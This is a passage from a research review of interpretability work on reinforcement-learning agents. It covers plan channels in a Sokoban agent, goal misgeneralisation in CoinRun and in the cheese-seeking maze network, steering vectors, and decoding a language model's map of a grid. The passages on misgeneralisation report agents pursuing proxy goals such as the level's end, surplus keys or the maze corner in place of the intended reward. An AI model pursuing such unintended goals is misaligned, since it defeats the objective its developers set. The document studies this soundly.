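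| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: trained probe | Random probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked, perhaps because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Their success varied greatly from one random probe to the next. The box edits in layer 3 are the most persuasive, because random edits there almost never had the same effect.

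Bush and colleagues also examined the network at intervals during training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once these square-by-square representations were well formed, as we would expect if the agent used the time to improve its plan.

### From probes to channels

By this point researchers could read the plan and change it, but they didn't know how the network constructed it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the agent from the 2024 study and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. They labelled 59 of them as path channels, which directly store the planned moves of the boxes, the agent or both. In a box-down channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will move down.

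To check the labels, they repeatedly erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, while still letting the channels respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they also did this to random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

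Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing along the earlier probes. On the lenient measure, where any alternative move counts, success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. The low scores for the agent's movements in 2024 were therefore partly due to the probes. The remaining gap arises because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

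With the plan's location known, the researchers could look at the kernels that connect one channel to another. Leaving out turns and several details of the network, the number $D(x)$ that a box-down channel holds at square $x$ changes roughly as follows:

$$D_{\text{new}}(x) = f\big(e(x) + k_1 D(\text{above }x) + k_2 D(\text{below }x) - w\,R(x)\big).$$

Here $e(x)$ is the input from the board. It starts a plan beside boxes and targets and is negative at walls. The term with $k_1$ extends a plan forward, because a box pushed down from the square above lands on $x$. The term with $k_2$ extends a plan backward, because a box pushed down from $x$ lands on the square below. $R(x)$ is the box-right channel's value at the same square, and subtracting it makes the two directions compete, as all four directions do in the real network. The function $f$ keeps the result within bounds.

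Taufeeque and colleagues call the kernels behind the $k$ terms plan extension kernels. Other kernels link one direction to another so that a route can turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to run straight until something blocks it. The kernels reflect how a push changes a box's position, so the network learned part of a model of its environment even though it was trained without one.

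### One plan on a small board

Consider a simplified version of an example in *Path Channels*, with nine squares:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | E (wall) | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

There is open floor above and to the left, where the agent can stand, and wall below and to the right. The box can reach the target by going down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The channels would develop like this:

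| Stage | Squares active in the down channel | Squares active in the right channel |
|---|---|---|
| Plan starts at the box and the target | A, F | A, H |
| Kernels extend it in both directions | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| One direction wins at A | A, D | G, H |

At first, F is active in the down channel because a box there could reach the target with one push down, and H is active in the right channel for the same reason. The kernels then extend the plan forward from A to D and B, and backward from F to C and from H to G. Both routes are now complete, but they conflict at A, where the box can't go both down and right.

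The two channels suppress each other at A, and the slightly stronger one wins. In the network's own version of this puzzle, that was the down channel, whose kernel reinforces itself a little more than the right channel's does. The competition ended during the network's second time step. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two channels compete, both routes stayed active.

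The network must then turn the plan for the box into a move for the agent. To push the box down from A, the agent has to stand above it, so one of the agent-down channels copies the box-down channel shifted up by one square. Another set of channels picks out the move planned for the square where the agent is standing, and a final set spreads that move across the grid, where the output stage reads it. Editing either of the last two sets changed the agent's next move about 99% of the time.

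On a full board, two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Separate long-term channels store the later push, outside the competition, until the first push has happened.

### What happens at a dead end

The same kernels can undo a plan. If a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the route through the extension kernels and weakens it, so another route can replace it. In one test level, a route growing backward from the target hit a wall, retreated and then reached the box another way. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the number at the wall positive, the route did not retreat, and the plan ran through the wall.

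They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had faded next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative numbers having other functions in short-term channels, such as settling conflicts between directions. This experiment fills much of the gap in Bush and colleagues' evidence for evaluation, because it identifies why the network abandons a route and shows that removing the cause preserves the route.

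### What the mechanism adds to "it plans"

The studies confirm the central part of the behavioural description. The agent stores a sequence of future moves, acts on it, improves it with more computation and drops routes that turn out to be blocked. Rules of thumb that don't represent future moves would not explain these results.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. The later work suggests that pieces of a route gain support from targets, lose it at obstacles and compete where they conflict, apparently without a step that ranks complete plans.

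Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude in *Path Channels* that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimisation. They compare the path channels to a value function because a stronger activation favours a move. Someone who requires search to compare whole plans, as the 2024 definition does, could accept all their measurements and still reject the label.

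The mechanism also gives a more precise account of the agent's apparent preference for short routes, which an observer would reasonably infer because training penalized every step and the agent usually takes the shortest path. Nothing in the path channels records a route's length. Routes extend about one square at a time, so a short route normally connects first and then suppresses the alternatives. This implies that the agent should take a longer route if that route starts extending early enough to connect first.

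Taufeeque and colleagues tested that on a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each, and the agent took the longer one. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the agent took the shorter one. The test used a single hand-made level, and the researchers had to edit the network's memory to create the situation. Still, an observer who had only seen the agent choose short routes would have wrongly predicted the first result.

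Another prediction concerns large boards. The agent's original output stage accepts only boards of the training size, so in 2024 the researchers replaced it to let the agent attempt larger ones. The agent solved some, but failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board was 16 by 16 or larger, however long it had to think. In the path channels, activations on a much larger board fade after 10 to 15 squares, so a long plan never connects. If this fading causes the failures, stronger kernels should help. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the dead-end level. A factor of 1.4 could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

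Much about the agent is still unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change which plan the agent chooses, for no apparent reason. Twenty-one of the network's channels have no clear label.

The main findings hold across training runs. Four more networks with the same architecture developed path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. Evidence from other settings is more limited. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different, non-recurrent architecture, but nobody has traced the mechanism in those agents in as much detail. Sokoban may also be unusually easy to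 interpret because the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

### Planning-like behaviour in an open-ended world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied an agent in a less orderly environment than Sokoban. The agent must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares, but it sees only a 9 by 11 window. It earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The agent is a model-free recurrent network whose memory is a list of 512 numbers with no built-in map.

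Much like foraging animals, the trained agents explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues modelled these choices statistically and found that agents tended to return to patches where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. Replacing the recurrent network with one that has no memory made performance much worse. A linear decoder could also use the recurrent network's memory to estimate the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that planning-like behaviour can emerge without an explicit world model.

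The evidence for memory is good, but the evidence for a plan is much weaker than in Sokoban. If an agent has regular habits, a decoder that can read its current position may also predict its later position, even if the network represents no route between them. The researchers compared their decoder with a baseline built from the agent's average movement, but this comparison doesn't rule out that possibility. The Sokoban probes had a harder task because they had to predict which way a particular box would leave a particular square.

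The position signal also depended on an extra training objective that rewarded accurate estimates of the agent's own location. Without that objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. So reward for survival alone did not produce the representation that the researchers offer as evidence of planning. In the Sokoban agents, the plan emerged without any such objective.

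The ForageWorld results come from behaviour and decoding. They don't include an edit that redirects an agent to a different patch, which would be the natural next test. Researchers could look for activations that indicate which patch the agent will visit next, change them while the patch is still out of view, and see whether the agent sets off for the new one. If it did, that would show that the network represents a destination and that this representation guides the agent's actions. To show that the network also plans a route, they would need to change an intermediate part of the represented path while leaving the destination alone.

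## The case against a single goal: the maze-solving agent

The question about the Sokoban agent was how it chose its moves, since nobody disputed its goal. Other agents stay skilful in new situations but seem to pursue different things in different places. According to shard theory, a view associated with Alex Turner, we should expect training to produce such agents. It gives an agent several influences on its choices, called shards, each strongest in situations like those where it led to reward. If so, "it maximises X" is the wrong form for a model of how the agent decides, whatever X is.

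In 2022 there was little evidence either way. A test would require studying the internals of a reasonably large network trained by policy gradients, and *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) noted that almost nobody had done so. Turner's team then ran such a test on a network that steers a mouse through mazes.

### Skill without the intended goal

The network came from a study of goal misgeneralisation by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To distinguish this failure from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in a new environment. Either the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, or it is following a fixed policy with no aim. The first explanation gives the path the probability

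$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each reward was beforehand. The second gives a similar sum over aimless policies, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a small grid. For an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, the negative log probability of its behaviour (lower means more likely) was 14.1 assuming it had a goal and 30 assuming it had none. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the figures were 72 and 69, so the definition correctly classed it as incompetent. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their video games they instead proposed a goal that fitted the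 behaviour they saw and tested some of the alternatives.

One game was CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

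The explanation that the agent wants to reach the end was also too simple. The training algorithm uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right.

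Another agent had learned to value keys, which were only a means to reward. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why training would not correct this. An agent that values keys for their own sake loses little reward in a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, because it still opens chests eventually, but in a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests its detours significantly reduce its reward.

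The stand-in an agent learns also depends on more than the reward. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, even though colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour in smaller mazes. It also gives a reason to be careful with such counts, since even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

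### Forecasts before the results

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized region in the top-right corner. Turner's team chose the network whose region was 5 by 5 squares. It controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network has no memory. At every step, it passes an image of the whole maze through 15 convolutional layers and outputs a probability for each move. It reliably found the cheese in training, but in testing the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

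Before publishing the findings, Turner asked readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which he posted as TurnTrout. Readers divided their confidence between a single objective that the network plans over, several goals that become active in different contexts, and something weirder. One reader put 80% on a single objective. Two put 10% on it, and a fourth put 0.5% on it and 99% on something weirder. The five readers who answered a related question gave probabilities between 60% and 85% that the team would conclude that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner.

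The team concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, so the reader who was confident of a single objective did badly. But the researchers also admitted a mistake in their first report, the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. They had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They came to think that its goals were richer than those two, which partly supports "something weirder".

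These forecasts are a modest test of shard theory, because the team wrote the questions after finishing its first phase of experiments and one forecaster had already talked to the team about the results. The researchers also recorded their own predictions and promised to publish them in a retrospective, but the four posts that TurnTrout (2023) gathered in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* do not include that retrospective. Turner proposed at least one experiment before the project started, which was to test whether how near the cheese looks affects the mouse's choices, apart from how many steps away it is.

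### Which mazes lead to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give the full account in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits off from the path to the top-right corner, and with the cheese outside the region where it was placed during training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

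They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of reaching the cheese from features of the maze:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 - b_1 d_{\text{corner}} - b_2 d_{\text{steps}} - b_3 d_{\text{line}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{corner}}$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, $d_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_{\text{line}}$ is the straight-line distance between those two points. All three weights were positive, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grows. The model was right in 82.4% of mazes it had not been fitted to, which removes a little over a third of the errors.

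An agent that wanted cheese and discounted delayed reward would care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance $d_{\text{line}}$, because it cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues therefore take the effect of $d_{\text{line}}$ as evidence that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. But the evidence for this effect is thin. The two distances from the decision square are correlated at 0.886, and leaving out $d_{\text{line}}$ lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. In a second batch of mazes, it did not help in some regressions. Among 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its weight was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

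The effect of the corner is much better supported. Leaving out $d_{\text{corner}}$ lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and its weight had the same sign in all 13 networks. In one maze, the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A fixed limit on how many extra steps the mouse will take for cheese can't explain both choices.

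A more elaborate utility function might explain the mouse's behavior. The researchers sketched one in which the mouse gains value at every step from being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted that it would predict the data well but had not done the calculation. McGregor and colleagues showed that for any system, some utility function will fit its behavior. So shard theorists need to show that their description predicts behavior in new mazes better or more simply, and a regression on one decision per maze can't establish that.

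Turner also argues from how the network was trained. The cheese could be on any open square of a 5 by 5 region, so going to the top-right corner would often have missed it and would not, by itself, have maximised reward. The network nevertheless acquired a pull towards the corner. He concludes that reinforcement learning does not simply select a goal that maximises training reward, with the network's biases breaking ties. A reader replied that nobody holds the view Turner rejects, because it implies that memorising the training data would always win. The reply seems fair as an objection to that extreme view, but it doesn't refute Turner's observation about the corner.

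### Eleven channels

Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese goal in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, or 32,768 activations in total. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high values wherever the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

If these channels matter only because they indicate where the cheese is, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40% of the time when it was somewhere else. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the location of the cheese, but other information in them also has some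 effect.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner had expected a larger contrast. Averaging over the whole maze may hide a few large changes at the squares where the mouse has to choose, which would explain why the two measures differ.

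### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The team's first and simplest attempt to change the mouse's behaviour used a "cheese vector". With the mouse at its starting square, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with cheese in the maze and again without it, then subtracted the second set from the first. If the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1).

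They subtracted this vector at every step of the episode. At the starting square, this restores the activations of a maze without cheese by construction. At other squares the activations differ, so the edit isn't guaranteed to have a sensible effect, yet in 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent instead.

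The top-right vector works in a similar way. The researchers edited the maze so that the open path extended farther into the corner, and took the difference between the activations for the edited and original mazes. Adding this difference to the network's activations drew the mouse farther into the corner than it normally goes.

| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
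| Add the cheese vector | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No change |

Applying both effective edits at once produced both effects, which supports the claim that the two pulls are at least partly separate. But if each vector controlled how strongly the mouse was drawn to something, reversing the edits should also have worked, and it did not.

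Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the cheese vector works by hiding the cheese from the mouse. Strengthening the signal that cheese is present does nothing for a mouse that already sees it. Grietzer's suggestion also explains why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In many mazes, the edited mouse behaved just as it did with the cheese removed, but in a few it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

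Researchers made a similar edit in 2020 to an agent that plays CoinRun. They found features in one layer that responded to particular objects, and changed the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. Deaths by buzzsaw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other deaths. The original agent died in 32.20% of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, so the edited agent must have had other ways to detect them. The researchers found interpretable features only in agents trained on many varied levels, and suspected that this variety produces them.

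### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the mouse to a chosen location, whereas subtracting a vector only makes it ignore something. They found the position matching that location in channel 55, one of the channels that track the cheese, and set that single activation to +5.5. The mouse often went to the chosen location and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated

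$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the moves on the direct path to that square. This is the typical probability of each correct move. In 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. At 0.647 a move, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after pausing or turning back.

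The edit works reliably for targets in the upper right, but its success varies a lot by location. Turner roughly estimated, without running the numbers, that changing about 11 activations works 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. One forecaster had been 75% confident that the team could not get the agent to those two corners of very large mazes even a third of the time by editing under 10% of activations. If Turner's estimates hold for mazes that large, the forecaster was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

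The edit works less well the farther a target lies from the path to the top-right corner. It still makes the mouse more likely to reach distant squares, but the mouse still tends to head for the corner. Putting real cheese on the target square works better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. They also don't know how the rest of the network uses the 11 channels.

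### Belief or motive?

Turner and his colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. In the comments on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the belief but not the motivation. Another reader thought that subtracting the cheese vector just stops the mouse from seeing the cheese, and so expected the vector to work in almost any layer before the network starts planning its moves.

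Grietzer replied that each cheese-tracking channel seems to start a different computation, which encourages the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42, for instance, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Turner replied that by "motivation" he meant the whole part of the network that draws the mouse towards the cheese, including the location signal. He added that any motivation will look like mere mechanism once someone has analyzed its parts.

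The first reader accepted that motives must be made up of simpler operations, but argued that the distinction matters for control. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing what it believes won't reliably produce the behaviour someone wants, but changing what it values might. Turner agreed that such edits would probably not scale to very capable systems and said control was not his main aim.

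The evidence favours reading the channels as a belief about where the cheese is, rather than an instruction to go there. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the training region, the mouse went to that location. When the activations came from a maze with cheese far from the region, the mouse usually ignored them, just as it ignores real cheese there. If the channels encoded an instruction, the mouse should have gone to the location in both cases. The channels seem to supply a location, with later computation determining how much it matters.

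A cleaner test would use an agent for which cheese is sometimes bad. The agent would train in blue mazes, where cheese earns reward, and red mazes, where touching cheese reduces reward. Researchers would then write a false cheese location into the channel. If the channel holds a belief, the agent should approach that spot in blue mazes and avoid it in red ones. If it holds a motive to go there, the agent should approach the spot in both. With a motive, researchers should also be able to change how long a detour the agent will make without changing the apparent location.

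The first test can't be applied to the original network. In training, cheese was always something to reach, so a signal meaning "the cheese is here" would have called for the same moves as one meaning "go here".

### Agents with several targets

A 2026 follow-up used a game with several targets. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. If each goal had its own channels, as the cheese seemed to, there should be blue-key channels, green-key channels and so on.

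The researchers placed each of four objects at the end of the same corridor and recorded the network's activations as the agent approached. In the layers they examined most closely, the same channels responded to all four objects. The channels' activity rose and fell in almost the same way for every object (average correlations were 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers), but its overall level differed between objects. Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the objects into distinct features, showed the same pattern.

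Since the objects differed mainly in level, the researchers tried adding one constant to every activation in a layer. They put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without the edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time, apparently out of habit. Adding 4.8 made it take the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, but the researchers could not predict which constant would select which object.

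The researchers attribute the choice of target to what they call spatial gating. Activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and rise towards zero around each object once the agent collects it. When the researchers set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth every time. After they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. They also say the negative values suppress future targets, but this fits poorly with the result, because removing suppression should have attracted the agent to those arms.

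The follow-up agent's target still depends on context, as shard theory predicts, but one shared mechanism seems to select it. This network offers less support for shard theorists' further expectation that goals consist of small circuits that researchers can influence separately. Someone who searched the network for a green-key channel and found none would be wrong to conclude that the agent never pursues the green key.

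These interventions also raise the question of whether they change the agent's beliefs or its motives. Zeroing part of the map might hide whatever is there, as subtracting the cheese vector seems to. Adding a constant is harder to explain that way, because it contains no information about where anything is. The researchers propose that a positive constant imitates the higher activations of a later stage of the game. If so, the agent heads for the green key because its activations now indicate that it already has the blue one, which is closer to a false belief about its progress than to a new preference.

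These findings come from one game, and mostly from a single snapshot of one network. That network had only five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese network, so it may share channels because it is small, not because it has several targets.

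## The case for revising behavioural and internal accounts together

The edits to the maze agents changed where they went, but it was often unclear whether the researchers had changed a belief or a motive. Behaviour can be ambiguous in the same way, as when the delivery robot drives to the red door while the parcel is hidden.

On the joint view, researchers can resolve such cases by estimating the agent's beliefs from inside the network and its preferences from its choices. Suppose a probe that has passed other tests indicates that the robot represents the parcel as beside the door. A robot seeking the parcel would then drive there. If the probe instead places the parcel at the west end and the robot still drives east to the door, it probably isn't seeking parcels. The probe could also be wrong, so researchers check which account fails in other layouts.

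### Revising in both directions

Researchers can use a decision model fitted to an agent's choices to decide which quantities to look for in its network. If the model assumes that a robot weighs a parcel's size against its distance, researchers can train probes for size and distance, then edit the activations those probes identify. They can also use the model's wrong predictions to choose which episodes to inspect. If the model correctly predicts the robot's route everywhere except in long corridors, researchers can compare the robot's activations in long and short corridors instead of searching through everything it computes.

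Researchers can use an internal finding to change the decision model's variables or rule. Suppose they find that the robot's parcel signal stays the same after someone removes the parcel. The relevant variable is then where the robot last saw the parcel, not where the parcel actually is. The revised model makes a testable prediction that the robot will drive to the old spot if someone moves the parcel while it is facing away.

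Taufeeque and colleagues completed this cycle with the Sokoban agent. Based on what they found in its kernels, they tested whether it would take a longer route that had a head start.

Researchers who can adjust both accounts can reconcile almost any findings. They can explain a wrong turn by supposing that the agent had a false belief, or explain away a decoded belief by supposing that the agent had an odd preference. So the evidence for a belief should not come only from the action it is meant to explain, and researchers must test whether the revised model predicts new choices better than the old one did.

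### Beliefs and goals inside a network

Chalmers (2025) describes a general form of this kind of project in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to be open. Researchers need to know which proposition a system represents as well as which concepts are active, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude, since a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or aim to cause one.

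Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A second system would take the computational facts about an AI and list the AI's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He expects the work to take decades.

Philosophers usually decide what an internal state represents by looking at the information it carries or at how the system uses it. Probes give evidence about information, and activation edits give evidence about use. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably need both. Looking at information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while looking at use often leaves several interpretations open.

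Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs about the surroundings. Researchers can train a probe for whether a board square holds a black tile by labelling examples from the board itself. To train one for whether a system wants to win, they would need examples labelled with what the system wants. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without such independent information. In practice, much of it would have to come from behaviour. His rough principle for desire also refers to action: a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

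### Why internal readings need varied behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods cannot distinguish some attitudes. Their main example is belief and acceptance, where accepting something means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. An engineer planning a repair may accept that a cable is weak although she believes it is probably sound. Both attitudes guide action, apply across many subjects and have to fit with the person's other commitments, so an internal state that meets these conditions could be either.

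Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Suppose a language-model agent refuses to delete some files, and a probe indicates that it represents their backup as missing. Researchers could tell the agent that the files are unimportant, which changes the stakes but not the evidence about the backup. If the probe's reading then changes, the agent probably only accepted that the backup was missing. Researchers could also show the agent a directory containing the backup, which should change a belief.

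The same difficulty affects intentions. Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a rhyming couplet. The model represented the line's final word in advance, but a rhyme it rejected also influenced how it wrote the line. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and carry out their plans in ways that leave it open. To decide between these readings, researchers could make the preferred word unusable partway through the line and see whether the model switches smoothly to the other rhyme.

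They also draw on a 2017 neuroscience argument about electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals that covered a fish's whole body. After observing how the fish catch prey, they realised that such signals were mostly for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

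Friedman and Duede conclude that internal methods are worth pursuing but are not the main source of evidence. Their examples support varying the situation more strongly than they support relying mostly on behaviour. In the test with the missing backup, researchers need to vary the stakes and the evidence, but they learn from the probe whether the agent's attitude has changed.

A more radical objection is that no amount of evidence would determine which attitudes an agent has. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies an argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, even if we assume the agent is rational. A thought log would then depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter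 constraints or reject the idea that an agent's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of it.

This objection means that agreement between a behavioural and an internal account does not prove that their shared decision model is the only possible one. The objection matters less when researchers are choosing between two particular models, because they need only find a situation or an edit for which the models predict different actions. If no such case exists, they can use either model to predict the agent's actions.

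### Comparing actions with a decoded map

To apply the joint view, researchers need to estimate an agent's beliefs separately from its actions. Arghal and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to reach a goal square on grids it could see in full. They first studied its behaviour by comparing its moves with the shortest paths on 300 grids. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. The agent made more mistakes on larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

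These results fit an agent that heads for the goal as well as it can, but tests with keys showed that this description was incomplete. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key.

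Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Their instructions to the model may also have contributed, since these explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick one up before opening a door. Repeating the test without those lines would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the behavioural description "seeks the goal" needs to include keys, which gives researchers a new variable to look for in the network. The study's probes covered the agent, the goal, walls and open floor, but not keys.

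Arghal and colleagues decoded the agent's map by training a probe to identify what was in a square from the square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt. A small nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and a linear one at most 39%. The resulting maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal. When the researchers used only the most likely square, they located the goal correctly 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20% on the largest, though the average error stayed below two squares.

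They then calculated the shortest paths on each decoded map and checked whether the agent's moves followed them:

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
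| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were optimal moves according to its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of its failures comes from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

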